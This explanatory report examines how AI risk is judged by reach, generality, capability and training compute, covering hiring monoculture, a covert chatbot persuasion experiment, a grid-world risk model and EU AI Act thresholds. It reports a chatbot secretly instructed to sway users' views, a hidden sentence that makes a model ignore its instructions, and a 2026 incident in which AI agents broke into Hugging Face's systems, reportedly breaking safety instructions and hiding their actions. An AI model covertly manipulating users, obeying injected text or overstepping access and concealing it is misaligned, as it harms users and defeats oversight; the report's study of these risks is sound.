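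Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. The models turned down about 42% of applications on average, and four independent decisions at that rate would leave only about 3% of people without a recommendation. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten jobs, 4% were turned down for all ten. That figure is less reliable because it represents only about 20 people.

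Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But someone would need to apply for about 25 jobs to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 jobs if the decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that did not all rely on one vendor. Total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is weakened because those researchers had designed the applications to be equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones might be rejected everywhere even if people judged them. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could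 not tell how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

Using models from different vendors may not prevent shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

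They also had 20 models rate real résumés, and simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the interview decisions were independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation about 20% got none, though some of them were presumably poor candidates. This is a problem for measuring risk by the number of users each model has, since ten models with modest reach may fail the same people as one model with a huge reach.

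Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. With a shared algorithm, the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses the same algorithm. They accept that a variety of algorithms can make better use of information about the candidates.

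Kim and colleagues simulated a whole job market and found that, with a shared model, applicants who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. Employers did worse, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs seems sound, but it does not apply to every decision. A bank that lends to everyone above a certain score has no fixed number of loans, so if all banks made the same error, fewer people would get credit. Even with jobs, a shared algorithm could leave the same ten people out of work year after year, while varied algorithms would spread the rejections among more people. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the scholars Creel and Hellman consider such repeated exclusion unfair even when the algorithm is accurate overall.

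Röttger and colleagues' definition of reach does not capture this danger well. Pymetrics had only 156 employers as customers, but its models assessed 3.4 million people. Like the claimants at the welfare office, these people would not count as users. A regulator worried about monoculture would have to count them and find out whether they could get a different assessment elsewhere.

### An experiment on covert persuasion

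The other part of the argument, that a biased chatbot gradually changes its users' opinions, is easier to test. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

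One group kept the ordinary chatbot for another eight weeks. The second group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

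The covert arguments moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open effect was about ten times as large.

One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the second group had encountered it, so the researchers gave all three groups an economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money. Still, 40% of the second group never saw an argument about basic income, and the views of those who did shifted by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. The passages on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in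 the open chat.

People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. This counts against the idea that small influences steadily build up in each user, at least over eight weeks. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that used covert arguments might lose customers.

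Velez and colleagues made persuasion easier than usual by choosing an issue on which few people have firm opinions and paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But they also made it harder by telling the chatbot to be discreet and not training it to persuade. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, whereas someone might use a chatbot for years. And a chatbot can express stereotypes or cultural assumptions in far more conversations than it can mention basic income, so the result is much better evidence about political persuasion than about the other biases that worry Röttger and colleagues.

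### What one percentage point means for a billion users

Multiplying the estimated political effect by the number of users gives a very uncertain total. One per cent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million people, but the confidence interval runs from 19 million people moved the wrong way to 44 million moved the right way.

A bigger problem is that the experiment gave people arguments against their existing view of basic income, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. If a million users were evenly split and 1% of each side switched, 5,000 people would move each way and total support would not change. A company with an agenda would push everyone in the same direction, but only the half who disagreed could switch, so it would gain 5,000 people rather than 10,000.

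The 1.2 billion people are also divided among many elections. Suppose a country has ten million voters, and three million of them use one chatbot that covertly favours a candidate. If half of these users already support her and 1% of the rest switch to her from her rival, the margin changes by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in such a race, but they expect covert persuasion to work less well when the issue is prominent or divisive.

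Open persuasion could matter more, but it requires people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote.

The number of people who have such conversations may therefore be a better guide to political risk than the total number of users. Suppose one model has 100 million users, 0.5% of whom discuss a policy with it at length, and another has 10 million users, 10% of whom do so. If both models argue for the same side and each conversation is as persuasive as the open one in the experiment, the first model changes about 105,000 minds and the second about 210,000, even though the second has a tenth as many users.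 The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose would not show this difference, because they count users but don't record what those users discuss.

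## The case that generality and capability decide the risk

The number of users also doesn't show how much one user can do with a model. If a model could guide an amateur through making a new virus, a single user might cause a catastrophe. People who judge risk mainly by generality and capability therefore ask how many kinds of task a model can do and how difficult those tasks are. They worry most about the few models that rank highest on both.

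### From generality to harm

The argument starts from the claim that a more general system can cause more kinds of harm. A language model can turn down reliable borrowers, as a loan-scoring tool can, but it can also write a computer virus or advise a patient to stop taking her medicine. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic works and sorts the large-scale risks they discuss into 13 categories, including discrimination, damage to democracy, warfare and loss of control. It does not assess how plausible any of these risks is, so the list shows the range of concerns about general models but does not measure how dangerous they are.

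Nobody can list all the uses of a general model in advance, and some failures appear only after a customer has adapted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. A company that wanted a friendlier chatbot could make the same change without noticing the increase in errors.

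A flaw in a general model also spreads to the products built on it. Suppose a welfare office and a children's publisher use the same model, and someone discovers a sentence that makes it ignore its instructions. A claimant could hide the sentence in a letter to the welfare office to move up the queue, and a teenager could use it to get gory scenes from the publisher's product. A similar flaw in a loan-scoring tool would affect only lenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such faults are hard to fix after release, because changing a model disrupts the organisations that rely on it.

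The last step is that dangerous abilities can arrive along with useful ones. A model that writes good software can also help write malicious software. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This point is most convincing for broad skills such as programming, where the harmful and harmless versions of a task share most of their steps. Specific knowledge is easier to separate. According to the same report, researchers have shown that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data.

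### The argument in 2023 and 2024

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used these concerns to argue for new laws. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and included Cullen O'Keefe, who later wrote the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (general models that people can adapt to many tasks) whose abilities could seriously threaten public safety, for example by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. The definition includes models that only might have such abilities, because a developer has to take many precautions before anyone knows whether a model has them.

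The case rests on three problems. The first is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more data and computation, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real. Even if they are not, a model can gain abilities after release. For instance, users found that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model can do more with a calculator and a search engine.

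The second problem is that safeguards often fail once a model is in use. People keep finding ways around them, and a developer cannot guard against an ability it has not discovered. The third problem is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted copies on public websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. So someone who could not afford to build an advanced model may still be able to get one.

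Because of these problems, Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for particular sectors would miss some of the worst risks. A regulator can inspect hospitals and power companies, but a criminal who downloads a model does not belong to a regulated sector. Anderljung and colleagues still considered sector rules valuable, and wanted to add duties that begin while a company is developing a model.

They left narrow models out of their definition, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic compounds. Someone who builds such a program either intends the harm or can foresee it, so targeted laws can address that harm. Their case for treating general models differently therefore depends on those models being unpredictable, and it would hold even if some narrow tool turned out to be more harmful than any chatbot.

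Anderljung and colleagues also conceded a point to people who judge risk by use, writing that the harmfulness of what a model does "may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". A model that writes advertising copy for a company can write disinformation for a propagandist. Narayanan and Kapoor later used much the same fact to argue for defences outside the model, whereas Anderljung and colleagues saw it as another reason why a developer cannot easily make a general model safe to release.

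Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, put more weight on capability. Their premise was that "more capable AI systems have larger impacts", partly because companies will use AI for more jobs as it becomes better and cheaper than human workers. They accepted that the benefits could be immense, as a cure for a disease would be. But they thought developers were spending far too little on safety to manage the harms, especially those from systems that pursue goals on their own.

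Bengio and colleagues were also sceptical of testing. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that doesn't show the ability in the test may do so in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. They therefore wanted developers of the most advanced systems to prove with a safety case that the risks were acceptable, which they expected to be easier for a system with limited abilities. They proposed scrutinising the few most powerful systems most closely and sparing small, predictable models. Stricter rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability.

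### The argument in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, repeats most of these points with newer evidence. It adds that engineers in older industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical target for reliability, while computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable guarantee that a general-purpose model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The report deliberately covers only risks that arise from the most capable general-purpose systems, and unlike the 2025 edition it leaves out bias, privacy and copyright. It is good evidence that these systems pose serious risks, but because it does not cover narrow systems, it cannot show that general-purpose ones pose more risk.

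Hardly anyone now argues that generality alone decides the risk. A more recent report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), gives generality less weight. Published in November by a writing group from Chinese institutions, it attributes major risks to a model's capabilities, generality and "depth of deployment" together. It also counts the most capable models in specialised fields as frontier AI, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow models. The EU AI Act, in a passage that Uuk and colleagues quote, states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that autonomy, access to tools and other factors also influence them.

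### Capability, generality and control

These versions of the argument mostly treat generality and capability together, since the most advanced models have a lot of both. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) separated them and added control, meaning how reliably and deliberately a system acts. Hernández-Orallo also helped lead a Cambridge project, CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, which examined whether more generality means more risk. It compared a translation program with a home assistant that takes on more and more daily tasks.

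Capability and generality are both measured from the agent characteristic curve, an idea borrowed from the statistics of exams. An agent here is any system that acts to complete a task. The curve shows how often the agent succeeds at tasks of each difficulty, with difficulty on the horizontal axis. Most curves start high and fall as the tasks get harder.

Capability is the area under the curve. Burden and Hernández-Orallo preferred it to an average score, which depends on how many impossible tasks the tester includes. If an agent solves all 100 tasks in a test, its average is 100%. If the tester adds 900 tasks that are too hard for it, the average falls to 10%, although the agent hasn't changed. The area under the curve stays the same, because the new tasks only lengthen the part where the curve is at zero.

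Generality is how steeply the curve falls as tasks get harder. If two curves have the same area under them, the one that falls more steeply must stay high for longer. Its agent can therefore do nearly everything up to a certain difficulty, with no group of easy tasks that it fails.

Control is defined as the opposite of variability, without using the curve. Variability is measured with entropy, which is low when an agent keeps visiting the same few places and high when it spreads its visits evenly over many.

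### A grid with pits

To give these ideas exact values, Burden and Hernández-Orallo described a simple grid world. An agent starts on one square and has to reach a goal on another within a fixed number of steps. It can move up, down, left or right. Some squares are pits, which trap any agent that enters them until the end of the round.

The difficulty h of a grid depends on how well an agent would do by moving at random:

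h = 1 − (probability that a random walker reaches the goal)

If a random walker reaches the goal 30% of the time, the difficulty is 0.7. With S(h) for an agent's success rate on grids of difficulty h, the other quantities are:

capability = area under S(h)

generality = steepness of S(h)

control = average of (Hₘₐₓ − H)

risk = average probability of falling into a pit

H is the entropy of the squares the agent visits, and Hₘₐₓ is its highest possible value. The average for control includes only grids on which the agent is very likely to succeed, while the average for risk includes all grids.

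Suppose a tester prepares 1,000 grids, spread evenly from difficulty 0 to difficulty 1. One agent solves every grid up to difficulty 0.5 and none beyond it. Another has trained only on grids with the goal in the upper half, so it solves all of those, whatever their difficulty, and fails the rest. If half the grids at each difficulty have the goal in the upper half, both agents solve 500 grids and have a capability of 0.5. A random walker gets the same result, since by definition its success rate at difficulty h is 1 − h.

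| Agent | Solved among the 500 easier grids | Solved among the 500 harder grids | Capability | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every easier grid | 500 | 0 | 0.5 | High: the curve drops all at once |
| Random walker | 375 | 125 | 0.5 | Medium: the curve falls steadily |
| Solves only upper-half goals | 250 | 250 | 0.5 | Low: the curve is flat |

The three agents have the same capability, 0.5, but could carry very different risks. The random walker wanders into pits that a better agent would avoid, while the agent that solves every easier grid may only run out of time on the harder ones. Burden and Hernández-Orallo call the random walker's capability low, and it is low compared with a perfect agent's 1.0. But a regulator who looked only at capability would treat all three agents alike.

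Control separates them better. On a grid of 16 squares, the maximum entropy is 4 bits. An agent that always takes the same route, spending equal time on each of four squares, has an entropy of 2 bits and therefore a control of 2, while an agent that spreads its visits evenly over all 16 has a control of zero.

### How more of a property can mean less risk

Burden and Hernández-Orallo started from the common intuition that risk rises with capability and generality and falls with control, then pointed out several complications.

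Very incompetent systems are also dangerous, because they fail at the jobs people give them. A system that ranked the welfare office's claims at random would do serious harm, but people can at least anticipate this kind of failure. As a system becomes more capable, it finds solutions with side effects nobody foresaw, and once it is better than people at a task, they can no longer predict exactly what it will do. It seems to follow that making a system more capable could first lower its risk and later raise it.

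Generality can make a system more predictable. If the welfare office's system ranks every simple claim correctly and fails only on complicated ones, a manager can send the complicated ones to caseworkers. If it fails on some claims of every difficulty, she can't use difficulty to decide which claims to send. A specialised system's failures can be predictable too, but only to someone who knows what it specialises in.

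If two systems are equally capable, the more general one also does worse on the hardest tasks. Failure is dangerous when the task is to diagnose a rare disease, but it protects people when the task is to design a virus.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo argued that an agent with more control, meaning one whose movements vary less, is less likely to leave a successful path and so less likely to enter a pit. They supported this by reasoning from the definitions, not by experiment, and the reasoning has a gap. An agent in a pit cannot reach the goal, so if control is measured only on grids where the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, its chance of falling into a pit on those grids is already at most 5%. Any larger danger must lie on the grids that the measure leaves out. Better control would reduce that danger only if agents that move steadily on the measured grids are also careful on the others.

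Consistency also helps only if the agent has the right goal. An agent that walks into a pit every time is predictable but unsafe. Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that deliberate action gives no assurance when a system's goals conflict with safety. They also warn that a system may gain control in another sense, by gaining power over its surroundings, and leave everyone else with less freedom.

### What a grid cannot show about society

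The grid contains one agent and one kind of accident. Nobody tries to misuse the agent, and no bystander gets hurt. Every pit is equally bad, whereas an unsuitable story and a stopped benefit payment differ in severity. In disaster researchers' terms, the model has a hazard but no differences in exposure or vulnerability. It also has no people who adapt, as fraudsters do when a bank improves its checks. Burden and Hernández-Orallo presented their definitions as specific to this world and expected more complex worlds to need new formulas.

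Measuring difficulty is another obstacle. A random walker provides a neutral scale for grids, but no such scale exists for the tasks people give a language model. If people judge difficulty by what they find hard, today's models are less general than they look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but failed at tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. Their curve would dip at the easy end, unlike that of a perfectly general agent.

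"General" therefore has two meanings, breadth and steepness, and a system can have one without the other. Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with breadth, the number of fields in which a model is useful. Steepness does not measure breadth, as Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge. A chess program that beats every player up to a certain strength and loses to everyone stronger has a very steep curve for chess, but it can do nothing else. The finding that generality can make a system more predictable applies to steepness, so it does not refute the claim that breadth makes a system more dangerous. The finding does suggest that developers could make broad models safer by removing the dips, even without making them better at hard tasks.

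### Whether generality is only a multiplier

Critics object that generality does no harm of its own. It multiplies a model's possible uses, but each use has its own risk, and a use that never happens adds none. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, supplies evidence for this view with a healthcare example in which the technology is the same but the stakes differ. General-purpose AI saves time on medical paperwork, a task that suits it well. Yet reportedly one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, so people also consult the same systems about possible diagnoses, where a mistake can be serious.

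Invented figures make the objection more precise. Suppose a model can do 200 jobs, and each would cause one unit of harm a year if somebody used the model for it. The welfare office uses it for one job, so the harm is one unit a year, the same as from a narrow tool with the same error rate. The other 199 jobs add to the risk only if someone can use the model for them. Defenders of the generality view reply that someone usually can. The office can restrict its staff to one job, but a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter might bypass the restriction, and anyone who downloads the model can remove it. The objection is therefore strong for a system that its owner has effectively restricted, but weak for a model that is free to download.

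Another reply is that some dangers come from the model itself, whatever its user intends. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel examined the break-in in a September brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said three conditions had come together: a goal that differed from what people wanted, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel was most concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

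Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this account and argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. It had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and only weak rules against harmful shortcuts, so they see a shortcut as the logical result. They also warn against treating the text that agents produce as evidence of intentions. In their view, the company should be liable for poor security and oversight, and talk of a misaligned model distracts from that.

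The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since the panel also names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Tucker and colleagues make a good case about who should pay, but liability is a separate question from which properties made the break-in possible. A much weaker model with the same goal, facing the same security gaps, would presumably have failed to get in, so the incident is reasonable evidence that capability matters, though the agents also needed access to the outside world.

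It is weaker evidence about generality, because a program that could only break into computers might have done the same. But whoever bought such a program would know what it was for, while a publisher that buys a general model for its children's stories may get the same ability without asking for it.

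## How generality is measured, and how well training compute stands in for it

The EU AI Act sorts models by generality and capability. It first separates general-purpose models from all others, then identifies the general-purpose models with systemic risk. Regulators rely on training compute at both steps because counting arithmetic operations is easier than measuring abilities.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

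Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may apply even to a model they never release to the public.

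The article does not specify how much generality is "significant" or how many tasks make a "wide range". One of the Act's explanatory notes suggests that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on a large amount of data. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model meets the criterion in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

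The two figures are related by a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To reach 10²³ FLOP, a model with one billion parameters must train on about 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), which is a very large dataset for a small model.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech or enlarges images is not general-purpose, however much compute its developer used, while a model below the compute threshold can still qualify if it handles many kinds of task. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), adds that a smaller version of a larger model remains general-purpose if the larger one met the criterion.

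### What counts as systemic risk

The second step is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's copy of the law as amended in July 2026. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. As Technology's Legal Edge explains, a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do.

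The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In doing so it has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
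- its reach among businesses in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Four of these criteria describe what went into the model or the form of its inputs and outputs, two are based on the number of users, and only the fifth concerns what the model can do. None measures whether the model has hurt anyone, although the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines systemic risk partly by actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

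Providers of models with this label must assess and reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

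### Measuring generality directly

Training compute would matter less if regulators could test for generality directly. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) worked out a way to do this for the Joint Research Centre in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. Two of them, Burden and Hernández-Orallo, had devised the grid world with pits five years earlier.

They started from a theory of human intelligence that underlies many IQ tests. Earlier researchers had adapted it into a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI. Burden and colleagues kept four of them as the domains in which a general-purpose model should be competent:

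- attention and search, such as finding the relevant item in a stream of data
- comprehension and expression, in words or another medium
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from a few examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The list leaves out memory, planning, navigation and social understanding, among others. They accept that someone else could defend a different choice.

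The method grades every question separately, because average scores on existing tests also depend on how hard the tests are and how easy they are to pass by guessing. It uses a collection called ADeLe, which has more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model uses a written guide to grade how much of each ability a question requires. Finding which of 40 payslips is missing, for example, would require a lot of search but hardly any reasoning.

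To measure one ability, the evaluator groups questions by the level of that ability they demand. The evaluator then discards any question that demands a higher level of another ability, since a model might fail it for lack of that other ability. The model's score is the level at which it answers half of the remaining questions correctly. A model that answers 90% correctly at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5 scores 4.

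This is a simpler use of the curve than in the grid world, where generality was the steepness of the drop. A model whose success falls gradually through 50% at level 4 gets the same score as one whose success drops sharply there. The new method measures generality as breadth, by comparing scores across domains.

Burden and colleagues want each level to correspond to a share of the human population, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 4 question. Testers can check the lower levels with a few dozen volunteers per question, but at level 5 they would need around 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer. For such questions, Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier ones or recruiting experts instead. This calibration is still a proposal, so a score of 4 does not yet mean that a model can do what only one person in 10,000 can.

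### Turning four scores into one decision

The law needs a yes or no, so someone has to combine the scores. The study considers three kinds of average. For scores a, b, c and d:

arithmetic mean = (a + b + c + d) / 4

geometric mean = (a × b × c × d)^(1/4)

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The alternative is a pass rule, which requires a model to reach the threshold in a certain number of domains. Suppose the threshold is 4, and a model scores 5 in three domains and 2 in the fourth.

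| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.25 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 3.98 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 3.64 | No |
| At least three domains must pass | Three pass | Yes |
| All four domains must pass | Three pass | No |

The arithmetic mean lets the strong domains make up for the weak one, while the harmonic mean is most sensitive to the weak one. Near the threshold, a small change in one score can also change a model's classification. If the weakest score rose from 2 to 2.1, the geometric mean would be 4.03 and the model would count as general-purpose. A company that wanted to avoid the label might therefore choose not to fix that weakness.

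Burden and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and found that the choice of average hardly mattered, because most real models are about equally good in every domain. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the three averages were 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. The choice of threshold mattered much more. They leave it to the authorities, but they describe 4.0 as a level that seems to match people's intuitions and give GPT-4o as an example of a model it would include. However, the averages they report for GPT-4o are all below 4.0, so that threshold would exclude it.

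A definition that excluded GPT-4o would be hard to defend, because people used the model for everything from homework to programming. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, averaged only 2.30. A threshold for deciding which models are general-purpose at all probably has to be far below 4. A threshold of 4 identifies models that are good at hard questions, which is closer to the Act's second step than to its first.

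### Checking compute against the scores

The same results can be used to test whether training compute is a good stand-in for generality and capability. If it is, models trained with more compute should score higher.

Within a family of similar models, larger models score higher on average. The study includes five of Meta's LLaMA models, with 1, 3, 11, 90 and 405 billion parameters, which score 1.61, 2.35, 2.63, 3.63 and 3.73 respectively. Four models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, score 2.85, 3.68, 4.13 and 4.40. But the gain per added parameter shrinks as the models get larger. The largest LLaMA model has four and a half times as many parameters as the next largest and scores only 0.10 higher.

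The relationship does not hold between model families. DeepSeek made its four models by distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. It took Alibaba's Qwen models and trained them further on the output of its own large model, R1. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 4.13, clearly above the 3.73 of the LLaMA model with 405 billion.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the larger model. It gives no figure for the distilled one, but the rule of thumb allows a rough estimate. A related Qwen model with 72 billion parameters took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Alibaba trained the smaller model on as much text, compute should shrink in proportion to the parameters:

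7.9 × 10²⁴ × 14/72 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Distillation on even ten billion extra tokens would increase the total compute by less than 0.1%, so the distilled model scored higher with about one twenty-fifth of the compute. The small model also depends on R1, but counting R1's training would probably not change which model used more compute, because R1 is not on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

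| Model | Average score | Training compute (FLOP) | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Distilled model, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | Probably below 10²⁵ | Probably not |

For these four models, the presumption applies to the two with the lower scores and misses the two with the higher ones.

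The comparison between OpenAI's two models is weaker evidence than the one between the open models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test results. That estimate assumes that compute and performance go together, so it cannot be used to test whether they do. Meta disclosed enough about LLaMA for its training compute to be calculated directly. The study's chart of ability against compute does not help, because its compute axis stops near 10²² FLOP and the largest LLaMA model used thousands of times more.

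The choice of domains may also favour the distilled model and o1-mini. Both are reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, and one of the four domains is quantitative and logical reasoning. A test of general knowledge or social understanding might have put the much larger LLaMA model ahead. The reversal therefore shows that compute is a poor guide to these four abilities across different kinds of model, but not that the distilled model is more general in every sense.

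All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have far more compute and most also reason at length, so the table cannot show how often ranking by compute now puts models in the wrong order. Later criticism suggests that the causes of the reversal remain. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cited distillation and reasoning models as reasons equally capable models may face different rules.

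### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

The first argument for using training compute is that it is easy to apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a developer can measure training compute precisely and estimate it before training begins. The developer then knows in advance whether it will have legal duties. Burden and colleagues' test can be run only once the model exists.

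Compute also predicts capability reasonably well when other things are equal, as the LLaMA scores show. Caputo notes that regulators can guess roughly how big an advance a planned model will be, because overall performance improves smoothly with compute and data.

A high threshold also spares small companies. In 2023 the policy researchers Toner and Fist noted that the models with the most compute cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so few start-ups would reach the threshold. And because compute comes from physical chips in large data centres, a government has some chance of noticing a company that fails to report how much it uses.

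Defenders can reasonably add that a trigger can rank some models incorrectly and still work, as long as it brings in most of the models that deserve a closer look, because the closer look can correct the mistakes. The Act works this way in principle, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Designation is harder, because the Commission must first notice a capable small model among hundreds of others.

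### Compute that the threshold misses

Training compute covers only the compute a developer uses before release, but a model also uses compute every time it answers. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 words of working instead of 100 does roughly a hundred times as much computation for that answer, and none of it counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold. Caputo argued in 2025 that companies were turning to longer reasoning because bigger training runs on ever more text were bringing smaller gains, though he acknowledged that others disagreed about the gains. His point about the law holds either way, because a threshold on training compute will understate the capabilities of any model that improves by reasoning for longer.

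Distillation and better algorithms lower the compute that a given ability requires. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could train a small model to copy much of the behaviour of a large one that someone else paid for. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to shrink a model cheaply, including pruning, which removes parts that contribute little, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely.

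Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, makes it harder to decide which compute to count. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune, which means training a finished model further to adapt it. If R1 writes a million worked solutions for a smaller model, the compute it uses to write them therefore counts toward the smaller model's total. This doesn't settle whether the compute used to train R1 should count too. Counting it for every model that learned from R1 would add the same operations to many companies' totals.

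According to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest LLaMA model, that is more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The distillation in the earlier example used less than 0.1% of the original compute, so it would be far below the threshold even if it transformed what the model could do. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, which the European Commission released in October 2025, proposes judging modified models by how their behaviour changes.

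Toner and Fist expected attempts to get around compute thresholds. An AI developer might split a large training run into smaller ones, as people do with large payments to avoid the reports American banks must file on transactions above $10,000.

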